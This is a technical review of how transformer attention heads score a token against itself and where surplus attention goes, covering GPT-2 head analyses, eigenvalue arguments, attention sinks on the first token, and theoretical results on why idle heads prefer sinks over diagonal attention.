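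x(i)ᵀ W x(j) + b_Qᵀ W_K x(j) + terms that depend only on x(i) and the biases

Terms that are the same for every attended token cancel in the softmax, including every term that contains the key bias. The query bias still matters because it adds a term that depends only on the attended token. This gives the self-score a linear part as well as a quadratic one, so reversing the sign of the token's vector x can change the score.

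Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, call this the self-assertion term. A term of 3 adds 3 to the token's score from every query that can attend to it, including its own, so despite the name, the term doesn't particularly favor the token's own position. In one first-layer head of GPT-2, the term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rarer tokens tended to get larger boosts. In another, the correlation was only −0.31.

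The query bias also cannot make two tokens each score the other above itself. It adds b_Qᵀ W_K (y − x) to one margin and subtracts the same amount from the other, so their sum does not change. In models without these biases, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the self-score is purely quadratic.

### What position changes

Rotary position embedding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the difference between the two positions. In O'Desky's notation, the score contains the factor R^(k−j), where R is the rotation for one step, k is the query position and j is the key position. For a self-score, k equals j and the factor is the identity, so the same vector has the same self-score at every position.

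An exact copy of the token further back doesn't enjoy this cancellation, so it can get a higher or a lower score than the token itself. The unrotated matrix W gives the self-scores of a rotary head exactly, but it gives other scores only once the rotation is put in. The sum of the two margins no longer reduces to the formula above either, because the rotation changes the scores between tokens and leaves the self-scores alone. (In later layers, x may itself contain information about position that earlier layers wrote into it. The rotation adds none to the self-score.)

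ALiBi, another position scheme, keeps W the same at all distances and subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each step between query and key. A token's score for itself has no penalty because the distance is zero, while every other position's margin falls in proportion to its distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, a token ten positions back must score 5 units higher before the penalty to keep the same margin.

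GPT-2 instead adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. Position then affects the self-score directly, because x is the sum of a token part and a position part. Multiplying out the score gives four products (token with token, position with position, and two mixed ones), and the query bias adds two more terms, one for the token and one for its position. Kamoda and colleagues calculated these six terms for the first layer of GPT-2 small from its weights, without running the model.

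Two of the terms in the score depend on position alone, and both favor nearby positions. The positional bias term rises steadily along the text. Since the causal mask hides everything after the current token, the token's own position usually gets the most from this term, followed by the positions just before it. The position-with-position term oscillates but is also high for nearby positions. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the weight was concentrated on the last few positions, and the oscillation almost disappeared.

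In real web text, the token at position 500 attended to its nearest tokens in head 7 (counting from zero), much as predicted. In head 1, it put most of its weight on itself. Head 1's token-with-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical and ranges from −47 to 127 before the division by 8, whereas its position term ranges only from about −40 to 0. Head 7's token term ranges from −35 to 31 and is not generally higher for identical tokens.

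The two heads seem to do different jobs. When a word spans two tokens, processing the second requires information from the first. Given the fragment "iens", head 7 ranks " sap" highest among 50,257 vocabulary items, which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token term identified pairs that often occur together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, head 7 reached 0.88 and head 1 reached 0.40. A high self-score would interfere with this task, since attending to "iens" itself provides no information about the token before it.

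### A head that avoids the current token

Head L1H5 of GPT-2 small, the sixth head in the second layer, does the opposite of head 1. A researcher who examined its attention patterns over hundreds of sequences described them with three rules. A token attends to others of the same category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday". It does not attend to itself or to other occurrences of the same word. If the text contains no other member of its category, it attends to BOS. The rules held for colors, months, numbers and names, and even for verbs and logical operators.

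To measure this, the researcher shuffled words from several hand-picked categories into one prompt and marked the positions that each word should attend to under the rules. The measure is the negative logarithm of the total attention weight on those positions, averaged over the words. A perfect head would get 0, and one that put half its attention on those positions would get 0.69. L1H5 did far better than every other head in the model. This is less surprising because the rules came from observing L1H5, but it does show that the pattern is unusual.

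The researcher then tested which inputs the head needs by ablating each earlier component, replacing its output with its average and checking whether the measure got worse. Ablating the token embeddings or the first feed-forward layer disrupted the pattern, while ablating the position embeddings or the whole first attention layer had almost no effect. L1H5 therefore responds to which tokens are present and hardly at all to their positions, unlike the first-layer heads whose weights favor close positions.

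Because neither position nor context matters much, each vocabulary item can be represented by a single vector, its embedding plus what the first feed-forward layer adds to it. The researcher multiplied these vectors with L1H5's QK matrix to get the scores between tokens. Scores were high between tokens in the same category but low between a token and itself. For "red", the highest-scoring tokens were other colors, such as "Green" and "Blue" in various spellings, and did not include "Red" or "RED". Clustering about 3,000 common English tokens by their scores also produced groups that made sense to a reader.

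The average score between two tokens was highest when their cosine similarity was about 0.95, slightly below a token's similarity of 1 with itself. The head thus appears to give the highest scores to tokens that are very similar but not identical. The exact value of 0.95 is not very reliable, because most pairs have similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, leaving few pairs near the peak. The low self-scores on the diagonal are stronger evidence because they can be checked for each token separately.

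The researcher next split the QK matrix into its symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. The symmetric part alone reproduced both the category blocks and the low diagonal. The skew-symmetric part had little effect on the pattern, although it is not tiny. It can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part.

The proposed explanation is that S has negative eigenvalues and that token vectors have large enough components in the corresponding directions to lower their own scores. The study reports that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues of S are negative. It then multiplies all the negative eigenvalues by a steering factor, rebuilds the matrix and recomputes the scores. As the factor fell from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, the diagonal became steadily stronger, and the category blocks remained visible.

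### What the eigenvalues can and cannot explain

The count of 33 turns out to carry no information about this head. To see why, write the self-score as the dot product of the token's own query and key, without biases:

q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

Each squared length is a sum of d squares, one per entry, so the self-score consists of d squares with a plus sign and d with a minus sign. Every entry of q + k and of q − k is a linear function of x. If the 2d rows of the query and key matrices are linearly independent, so are these 2d functions.

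Sylvester's law of inertia states that every way of writing a quadratic form as a combination of squares of independent linear functions has the same number of plus signs and the same number of minus signs. The eigenvalue formula is another way of writing the self-score as such a combination, so S has exactly d positive and d negative eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. The independence condition requires the vectors to have at least 2d dimensions, and in that case it fails only for exceptional matrices. One exception is a model with shared queries and keys, because q − k is always zero.

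GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional vectors and 64-dimensional heads, so the symmetric part of each head should have 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 that are zero. O'Desky proved the general result and found the same even split in all 9,512 heads. The study of L1H5 refers to the 64 eigenvalues of S without explaining that number, but S has 128 nonzero eigenvalues. O'Desky identified the 64 as the largest in magnitude, of which 33 are negative. Of all 128, 64 are negative, as in the model's 143 other heads, including any that attend mostly to the current token.

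The sizes of the eigenvalues do differ between heads. O'Desky sorted the heads by whether the positive or the negative eigenvalues of S were larger overall:

| Model | Heads | Positive larger | About equal | Negative larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-350M | 384 | 78.9% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| All fourteen models | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

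For a vector pointing in a random direction, the expected self-score is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, so a head with larger negative eigenvalues would tend to give low self-scores. But token vectors do not point in random directions. The roughly 42 heads of GPT-2 small in the last column therefore do not necessarily avoid the current token, and a head outside that column could avoid it if its tokens lay mostly along the directions with negative eigenvalues. O'Desky likewise cautions that such measures don't identify what a head computes.

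Part of the original explanation still holds after this correction. In L1H5, "cat" gives "dog" a higher score than it gives itself, and "dog" does the same for "cat". By the formula for the two margins, this requires negative eigenvalues, and a query bias could not produce it. But practically every head has negative eigenvalues, so they can't be what distinguishes L1H5. The difference must be that in L1H5, members of a category differ from each other mainly along directions with large negative eigenvalues, while sharing components along positive ones. One could test this by computing (y − x)ᵀ S (y − x) for pairs from the same category and comparing L1H5 with other heads. The explanation also covers only the low self-scores, not why attention goes to BOS when no relative is present, which depends on the score that BOS gets.

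The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying the negative eigenvalues by a factor α below 1 changes the self-score of x by

(1 − α) × the sum of |λ(k)| [u(k) · x]² over the negative eigenvalues

This is never negative, so lowering α must strengthen the diagonal in any head, whatever the head does in the model. The experiment was therefore bound to show a stronger diagonal. It is more informative that the category blocks survived, because the scores between different tokens could have moved up or down.

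The researcher also measured the effect on a computed map of scores before softmax. The edited matrix never ran inside GPT-2, so the experiment did not measure how much weight tokens then gave themselves in a text, or whether the model's predictions changed. It therefore does not establish the study's claim of direct causal control over self-attention. Putting the edited matrix into the model is also not straightforward, because a product of 64-dimensional queries and keys has a rank of at most 64. The full symmetric part S has a rank of 128, so the head cannot represent even the unsteered S.

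One could instead add the change to the head's scores while the model runs, or look for the closest matrix that does fit. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses the second approach in models that process images and text. The method weakens the dominant components of a head's QK matrix, then calculates a new query matrix whose product with the unchanged key matrix approximates the edited one, so the edit becomes part of the model's weights. Applying a similar procedure to L1H5 would show whether raising the self-scores makes tokens attend to themselves in real text, and how much attention their relatives and BOS lose.

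## Where does attention go when no token matches?

L1H5 is one of many heads that attend to one fixed position when no token matches. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when there is no match, and in most language models the excess attention goes to the first position.

### From BERT's separator to the first token

In 2019, Clark and colleagues measured how much attention each head in BERT pays to each type of token. Many heads favored tokens with little meaning of their own. Early heads often attended to the classification token at the start of the input, middle heads to the separator token, and deep heads to periods. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reproduces this result as an early observation of attention sinks.

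The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues (2023), who worked on language models that process endless streams of text. To save memory, these models can keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. They found that performance collapsed once the first tokens were discarded, and that keeping those tokens permanently made generation stable far beyond the training length. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, lists this among the practical reasons to study sinks.

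Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) later measured how common sinks are in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They averaged the weight that each head's queries put on the first position and counted the head as a sink head if the average exceeded 0.3. They chose this cutoff for their analysis and say there is no principled way to choose it. The table gives the share of sink heads for three kinds of input.

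| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most sinks remain when the tokens are random, so the first position attracts attention largely regardless of content. The last column shows that this position needs a different vector from the others to stand out. Mistral and Llama use rotary position embedding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. If a text repeats one token, every position averages copies of the same value, so all positions carry the same vector through every layer. The first position then no longer stands out, and attention spreads. In GPT-2, position vectors still make the positions differ, which probably explains why most of its sinks survive.

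### A key that most queries match and a value close to zero

Within the first few layers of Llama 3 8B, the vector at the first position grows far longer than the others because a few of its entries, called massive activations, become enormous. When the model rescales the vector to a standard size, these entries make up most of its length and the rest shrink. Each head therefore receives a vector that points almost entirely along a few dimensions, and it can learn to treat that direction differently from ordinary tokens.

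Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key would normally mean a low score, but the first token's key lies at a small angle to most queries, which more than compensates for the key being short.

The sink's score also hardly depends on the query token. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) appended each of 128 random tokens to a short text and recorded that token's scores in one layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Across tokens and heads, the scores for the sinks varied far less than those for other positions.

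Massive activations contribute to sinks in some models, but a sink can form without them. In a small model Guo and colleagues trained, zeroing out the first layer removed the oversized vector and returned the first token's scores and values to normal. Yet their one-layer models had sinks without oversized vectors, as did a three-layer model they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimizer.

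Gu and colleagues tested the roles of the key and the value by giving every head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, with a value fixed at zero. Unlike a bias added to every key, the extra key competes with the tokens' keys for attention. In a model with about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18 percent to zero, while 73 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink. The model predicted text equally well and had no massive activations. When they fixed the extra value at a vector of length 20 instead of zero, only 1.5 percent of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26 percent had a sink on the first token again. A sink therefore needs a small value as well as a key that draws attention.

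### The sink score as a threshold

Suppose the sink is at position 1. The head's output before the output matrix is then

r(i) = a(i, 1) v(1) + [1 − a(i, 1)] r̄(i)

where r̄(i) is the weighted average that the head would return if the sink were absent. By the log-sum-exp identity, the weight left for the other positions is the logistic function σ of L(i, 1) − s(i, 1), where L(i, 1) is the log-sum-exp of their scores. If the sink's value is zero, the first term disappears:

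r(i) = σ(L(i, 1) − s(i, 1)) r̄(i)

The sink multiplies the output's length by a number between 0 and 1 without changing its direction, so it acts as a gate. Since the sink's score is nearly the same for every query, it serves as a learned threshold. The gate is half open when the log-sum-exp of the other scores, including the token's own self-score, equals the sink's score. One strong match or many weak ones together can open it.

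For example, suppose the sink scores 8 and has a value of zero. The token can also see one candidate, plus 200 positions that score 0, including its own.

| Candidate's score | Gate | Candidate's weight | Candidate's weight without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.168 | 0.113 | 0.669 |
| 8 | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.937 |
| 10 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

Without the sink, a candidate that scores 6 gets two thirds of the attention because its score is far above the others. With the sink, it gets about a ninth, and the head's output is small. The sink therefore makes the head's output depend on how good a match is, not only on which match is best.

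The first row also suggests why streaming models collapsed. If the system deletes the sink, the total weight on the remaining positions rises from 0.063 to 1, and the head writes an average of 201 unrelated values at almost 16 times its former strength. The sink's value was close to zero, but its term in the softmax denominator had kept the head's output small.

A fixed threshold keeps a head's attention off non-matching tokens only up to a certain text length. If the sink scores 8, about 3,000 positions that score 0 together take half the attention, although none of them matches. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that the share of sink heads tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a stricter cutoff for what counts as a sink head.

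### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained the 60-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more pronounced. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, and too little training data prevented them from forming. Sinks formed with every position scheme tested, including a model with no position encoding.

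The training data also influence where the sink forms. Replacing the first token of each training sequence with a random one raised the share of sink heads to 27 percent. Replacing the first two tokens moved the sink mostly to the second position, where 14 percent of heads had a sink, compared with 2 percent at the first. When Gu and colleagues always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that token.

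Guo and colleagues studied how an attention sink grows by training a transformer with one layer and one head on an artificial task that requires attention only some of the time. Each sequence starts with BOS, and most characters depend only on the character before them, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding position when it was at a trigger. Everywhere else it attended to BOS, whose value was the smallest in the sequence, and the feed-forward layer predicted the next character. Zeroing the head's output made the copying worse than chance but did not affect the other predictions.

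They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. Both kinds of error were close to zero after about 1,000 steps, yet the score of BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking. They attribute this to the two changes reinforcing each other. Attention to BOS does little harm when its value is small, so training raises its score. Once BOS receives most of the attention, any content in its value disturbs many predictions, so training shrinks the value further. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that with a small constant value the score grows like half the logarithm of training time.

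The same theorem shows that the simplified model has equally good solutions without a strong sink. The value of BOS can exactly cancel the contribution of the other tokens because the analysis assumes that every sequence contains the same number of each character. Training did not produce such a solution, and the assumption would not hold for real text.

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero) in Llama 2 7B attends to the first position on Wikipedia articles but to varied positions on GitHub code. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This intervention is stronger evidence than the attention pattern that the head is dormant on Wikipedia text, because it tests whether the model uses the head's output.

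Saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B show how sinks develop in a large model. In layer 24, the first token and the period together soon received 90 to 100 percent of the attention. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors shrank while the first token's score lead grew roughly with the logarithm of the step number, as in the artificial task. These measurements come from one layer and one text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", so they do not show how much the process varies across the model.

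### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Another explanation for sinks concerns the whole network. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens so thoroughly that they become indistinguishable.

The mathematical argument concerns how strongly a small change to one token's input can affect another token's final vector. Information can travel between the two positions along many paths, each passing through one position per layer. Multiplying the attention weights along each path and adding the products gives an upper bound on the effect, apart from a constant. The derivation treats the weights as fixed. Attention weight placed on a sink is not available to paths between other tokens, so sinks lower the bound.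 The actual effect could be well below the bound with or without a sink.

To measure the effect in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The change altered the other tokens' vectors much more when they left out BOS, but some of that spread may have occurred because removing BOS damaged the model in other ways. In their own 120-million-parameter models trained with BOS always in first position, leaving it out eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

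The view that sinks limit mixing predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, because longer texts cause more mixing. Among models of the same size, each trained on 5 billion tokens, those with a training length of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those with longer training lengths had many more, at comparable loss. The gate formula gives a different explanation for this result. A head with more irrelevant positions in its context needs a higher sink score to stay equally closed, whether or not mixing would harm the rest of the network.

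Barbero and colleagues also expected larger models to have more sinks. With a cutoff of 0.8, they counted 46 percent of heads as sink heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. They write in their introduction that almost 80 percent of the attention in the largest model goes to BOS, but the count implies only that BOS receives at least 63 percent on average. Gu and colleagues compared five model families with their lower cutoff and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

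The two accounts are compatible, since a dormant head also does not mix tokens. One head that Barbero and colleagues examined, in the first layer of Gemma 7B, fits both. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Among the tokens they plotted, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

### A task that requires a sink

Training might produce sinks even if other solutions would work equally well. But Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention can't solve one type of task accurately without a sink. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does, with one trigger in each sequence. At the trigger, the model must return the average of all tokens up to and including the trigger, except BOS, and it must return zero at every other position.

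Each token is a vector with at least five entries. Three of them indicate whether it is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are zero for BOS and hold random content for other tokens, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The theorem covers a single softmax head without a feed-forward layer or residual stream. The head's error is defined as the worst case over all sequences and positions. If this error is small enough, the head must put almost all its attention on BOS at every position other than the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired.

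The proof is by contradiction. BOS can attend only to itself and must return zero, so its value must be close to zero. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Even if other tokens' values cancel this contribution, the head must also return zero on very short sequences. There, the token's weight can only be higher because it has fewer competitors, and too few other tokens are present to cancel its contribution. The token's own value must therefore be close to zero too.

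This causes an error when the same token comes just before a trigger, because the head must then include the token's content in the average. Since the token's value is nearly zero, changing the token can move the output only along the direction of the trigger's value. With two or more content entries, some pair of such tokens has correct averages that differ in another direction, so the head returns a wrong average for at least one of them.

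The same value matrix cannot transmit a token's content at the trigger and erase it elsewhere. Away from the trigger, the attention weights must instead exclude the content by going to BOS, the only token that can receive them harmlessly. The cancelling solution in Guo and colleagues' simplified model is impossible here because the content varies at random between sequences, so no fixed value can offset it.

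Ran-Milo proved a weaker result for several attention layers in sequence. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions in almost all sequences whose trigger is in the third position or later. The theorem does not establish which layer has the sink, and it too leaves out feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

ReLU attention can solve the task exactly without a sink. It replaces negative scores with zero and, in this version, divides the results by the number of positions other than BOS, so the weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo constructed a head in which the trigger query scores 1 with every token except BOS, so the trigger position gets the average. All other queries have scores of 0, so their weights and outputs are zero.

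In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, a trained softmax head put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, with little variation across 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU head reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on BOS. Models with residual connections and several layers and heads showed the same contrast, although one head in a softmax model with four layers of four heads had no sink. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with a billion parameters. When they trained it with sigmoid attention, whose weights, like those of ReLU attention, need not sum to one, the share of sink heads fell from 45 to 2.5 percent.

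Under the theorem's conditions, a head that must sometimes output zero needs a sink. In a full language model, a head's output need not be exactly zero, and a later layer could cancel it. It is therefore unknown how many sinks in these models are necessary to produce a zero output.

### Do some sinks carry information?

Su and colleagues reserve the term "attention sink" for tokens that receive high weight but contribute little information, so a sink cannot be informative under their definition. If the term refers only to the pattern of attention, a sink with a sizable value vector could send the same vector to every token that attends to it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues examined this possibility in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (June 2026) using vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token.

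They first trained small models on two artificial tasks. One required a head to return zero for some tokens and reproduce the others, and the head learned a sink with a value near zero. The other required a two-layer model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. The first layer of this model attended almost entirely to the selected token, whose value vector was about as long as the other tokens'. The attention patterns looked alike in both tasks, but only the second sink contributed to the output. That output had a rank close to one, meaning that all positions received nearly the same vector.

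Fesser and colleagues then looked for both signs in DINOv2-G, a large trained vision model. In the early and middle layers, they found sinks with value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and outputs of rank close to one. They call this second kind broadcast sinks.

Changing the values while the model ran confirmed the difference. For the near-zero sinks, replacing the value with zero barely affected the final patch vectors, whereas inserting an ordinary token's value disrupted them. For the broadcast sinks, replacing the value with zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the sink value from another image had a much smaller one. The broadcast sinks therefore added a vector that affected the output but was largely the same for every image.

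These interventions separate three cases if the attention weights stay unchanged:

| New value at the sink | Gate | Fixed vector | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Little effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Sink value from another input | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Value of an ordinary token | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |

Deleting the sink is a poor substitute for these tests because it also raises every other attention weight in the row. A large effect could come from the higher weights or from losing the sink's value vector.

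Language models allow fewer possibilities than vision transformers, where every token can attend to every other. Under a causal mask, BOS in the first position has the same value in every text, so it can supply a fixed vector but no information about the text. Swapping in its value from another text would change nothing, so the useful test is to zero it. A period later in the text can attend to the words before it and could pass on information about them. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, the values of the period and the first token both shrank, which suggests a gate, but a short value vector could still affect later layers. Swapping the period's value between texts that differ before it would test this directly.

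## Why do idle heads use the first token more often than the token itself?

Under softmax, a head with nothing to pass between tokens can stay idle by having its tokens attend either to a sink whose value is near zero or to themselves, which is called diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues compare the two patterns by distinguishing a hard switch from a soft one. With a hard switch, the head writes zero to the residual stream at an idle token. With a soft switch, it passes nothing between tokens but may still write W_OV x(i), a transformed copy of the token's own vector. A sink with a value of zero meets both definitions, while diagonal attention normally meets only the second. The definitions apply to each token separately, so a head can be idle at one token and active at the next.

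In 256-token texts from four datasets (short stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and Python code), 6 percent of the heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B put at least 40 percent of their attention on the token itself. Uniform attention would put only about 2.4 percent there. Almost all of Llama's heads are sink heads, so its 0.6 percent is more than a tenth of its non-sink heads. The analyst chose the 40 percent cutoff, and a head just above it could still take more than half of its input from other tokens.

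### Preventing mixing does not require a sink

According to Barbero and colleagues, sinks help by reducing mixing between tokens. Diagonal attention would prevent mixing just as well, so this benefit can't explain why sinks are more common. Mixing also doesn't always make tokens more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that averaging alone can only draw their vectors closer together. However, multiplying by W_OV and adding the result to the residual stream can counteract this.

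Súkeník and colleagues include both steps in a theorem about a single attention layer. They move the attention pattern gradually from fully diagonal to even attention over all visible tokens, and ask how the average cosine similarity between tokens changes. Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens, E an average over pairs, and β the length of the residual vectors relative to the rescaled ones that the head reads. Then:

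- if β E[Δᵀ W_OV Δ] > 0, similarity rises steadily as attention becomes denser;
- if β E[Δᵀ W_OV Δ] + E[|W_OV Δ|²] < 0, similarity falls steadily.

In the first case, a head that attends only to the token itself would reinforce what distinguishes the tokens, and spreading the attention averages this reinforcement away. In the second case, for example with W_OV = −½ I and β = 1, diagonal attention turns each x into x/2, which leaves all angles between tokens unchanged. Spreading the attention evenly instead subtracts half the average of the tokens so far, which removes part of what they have in common and makes them less alike. If neither condition holds, no general prediction follows from the theorem.

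The theorem is about an approximation to the cosine similarity and assumes that all pairs of tokens have the same statistics. In the abstract on the conference website, Súkeník and colleagues write that dense attention "provably smooths more" under the right conditions, but the paper's wording, "is expected to smooth more", fits the result better. Still, the approximation was close in the models they tested, and for individual heads at 512 tokens it was always within 0.1 of the measured similarity.

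They also show that for any one set of linearly independent token vectors, some W_OV preserves all the angles even under even attention. A trained head has to use the same W_OV for every text, so they measured the effect in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B. On average, W_OV alone made the tokens less alike, and the attention pattern then slightly more than reversed this. The net increase in similarity was larger in heads with nearly even attention. Replacing each head's pattern with even attention raised similarity much further, though less so in GPT-2 XL. Roughly half the heads met the first condition and few met the second, so in trained models denser attention usually makes tokens more alike. A head can avoid this with a sink or diagonal attention.

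### Why a zero output requires a sink

Attending to the first token differs from attending to the current token when the head must write exactly zero. Súkeník and colleagues consider a head that must write zero at dormant tokens and the content of an earlier token at copy tokens. The first token, BOS, has a value of zero, so the head can write zero by attending to it. At a dormant token, the head could also write zero without this sink, by attending to the token itself if its value were zero, or to several tokens whose values cancel.

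The first alternative fails if later copy tokens need the dormant token's content. The proof assumes that the head's outputs over all texts span as many dimensions as its inputs. Each output is a weighted average of vectors W_OV x(j), so W_OV must preserve the dimension of the inputs' span and can't map any nonzero vector in that span to zero. The dormant token's own value is therefore not zero.

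For the values to cancel, the head would need W_OV [a(i, 1) x(1) + a(i, 2) x(2) + …] = 0, where the sum leaves out BOS. Since W_OV maps no other vector in the span to zero, the sum in brackets must itself be zero. By a second assumption, the token vectors in every text are either linearly independent or lie in a strict half-space, meaning they all have a positive component along some common direction. If they are independent, the sum is zero only when all its coefficients are zero. If they lie in a half-space, the positive components can't cancel in a weighted average. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) can cancel in their second entry, but every weighted average of them has a first entry of 1. The weight on all tokens other than BOS must therefore be zero, or close to zero with real softmax.

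The same reasoning gives a sharper version of Ran-Milo's theorem on the trigger task. If the head's worst error is η, it puts a weight of at least 1 − Kη on BOS at every non-trigger position in every sequence, where the constant K does not depend on the model.

The assumption about dimensions is harder to apply to a trained head. In GPT-2 small, the OV matrix has a rank of at most 64, so it maps a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero. If the inputs span more than 64 dimensions, the outputs can't span as many. Súkeník and colleagues checked the weaker condition that a head's value vectors nearly fill the head's dimensions. This was true in the middle layers of their models, except for GPT-2 on code with many repeated tokens. A trained head could still give some dormant tokens a value of zero, because it may never need to copy the part of their content that it discards.

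Interventions on trained models give more direct evidence that idle heads depend on the sink. In Fesser and colleagues' vision model, zeroing the values of sinks that were already near zero did not disrupt the final patch vectors. Removing the attention to those sinks did, presumably because the weight went to patches with ordinary values.

### When a head can represent a sink

For a head to use BOS as a sink, its QK matrix W must give BOS a higher score than every other token, including the querying token. Súkeník and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists exactly when the vectors of the idle tokens lie in a half-space and the differences b − x(i) between the BOS vector b and each other token's vector also lie in a half-space. The first condition rules out two idle tokens with opposite vectors, because they would give every key opposite scores, so if BOS scored highest for one, it would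 score lowest for the other.

If every other token has a negative dot product with the BOS vector b, the matrix W = −c b bᵀ with c > 0 meets both requirements. Leaving out the √d scaling, a query x gives BOS the score −c (x · b) |b|², which is positive, and any other token y the score −c (x · b)(y · b), which is negative. Its self-score is −c (x · b)², which is also negative. For example, if all vectors have length one and every other token has a cosine of −0.2 with BOS, then BOS scores 0.2c and each token's self-score is −0.04c. Because b is the same in every text, one matrix works for all of them, at least without rotary position embedding.

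The measurements fit this condition closely. Súkeník and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between BOS and each of the 256 other tokens at the input of every attention layer in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. In the inner layers, every similarity was negative. The negative similarities also put all the tokens in a half-space, as the argument about cancelling values requires. It is not yet known which part of the network turns the tokens away from BOS.

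### The cost in the simplest case

A soft switch can work with either BOS as a sink or diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues argue that models use the sink because it needs smaller weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favors solutions with small ones.

The relevant measure of size for a QK matrix W_QᵀW_K is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The quantity ½(|W_Q|² + |W_K|²), where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries, is at least as large as this norm, and the two are equal when W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that this equality holds at every stationary point of training with a penalty on squared weights. They also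 show that the gap shrinks exponentially fast under idealized gradient descent. In the trained weights of Llama 2 7B, the two quantities are almost equal.

Now suppose BOS and T other tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one. We again leave out √d, and we want the chosen position's score to exceed every other position's by κ.

- For a sink, every token gives BOS a score of κ and everything else 0. The QK matrix has one column filled with κ and zeros elsewhere. It has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is κ√(T+1).
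- For diagonal attention, every token gives itself a score of κ and everything else 0. The matrix is κ times the identity, with T + 1 singular values of κ, so its nuclear norm is κ(T+1).

With T = 255, the sink pattern requires 16κ and the diagonal pattern 256κ. At κ = 10, both give the chosen position about 98.9 percent of the attention. The sink pattern requires less because all idle tokens can share one key, while in the diagonal pattern each token must match a different key.

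Diagonal matrices with a smaller nuclear norm may exist, because under a causal mask a token has to outscore only earlier tokens, and those could have negative scores. But comparing each token only with the one before it shows that the nuclear norm must still be at least κT/2, or 127.5κ here, about eight times that of the sink.

### When the idle token's update is useful

If the update that diagonal attention writes to an idle token harms later predictions, a sink is preferable no matter how large its weights must be. If the update is useful, a model that uses a sink has to produce that update in the feed-forward layer, which requires additional weights. Súkeník and colleagues therefore compare sinks and diagonal attention by the sum of all squared weights in a block that has one attention head and one feed-forward layer.

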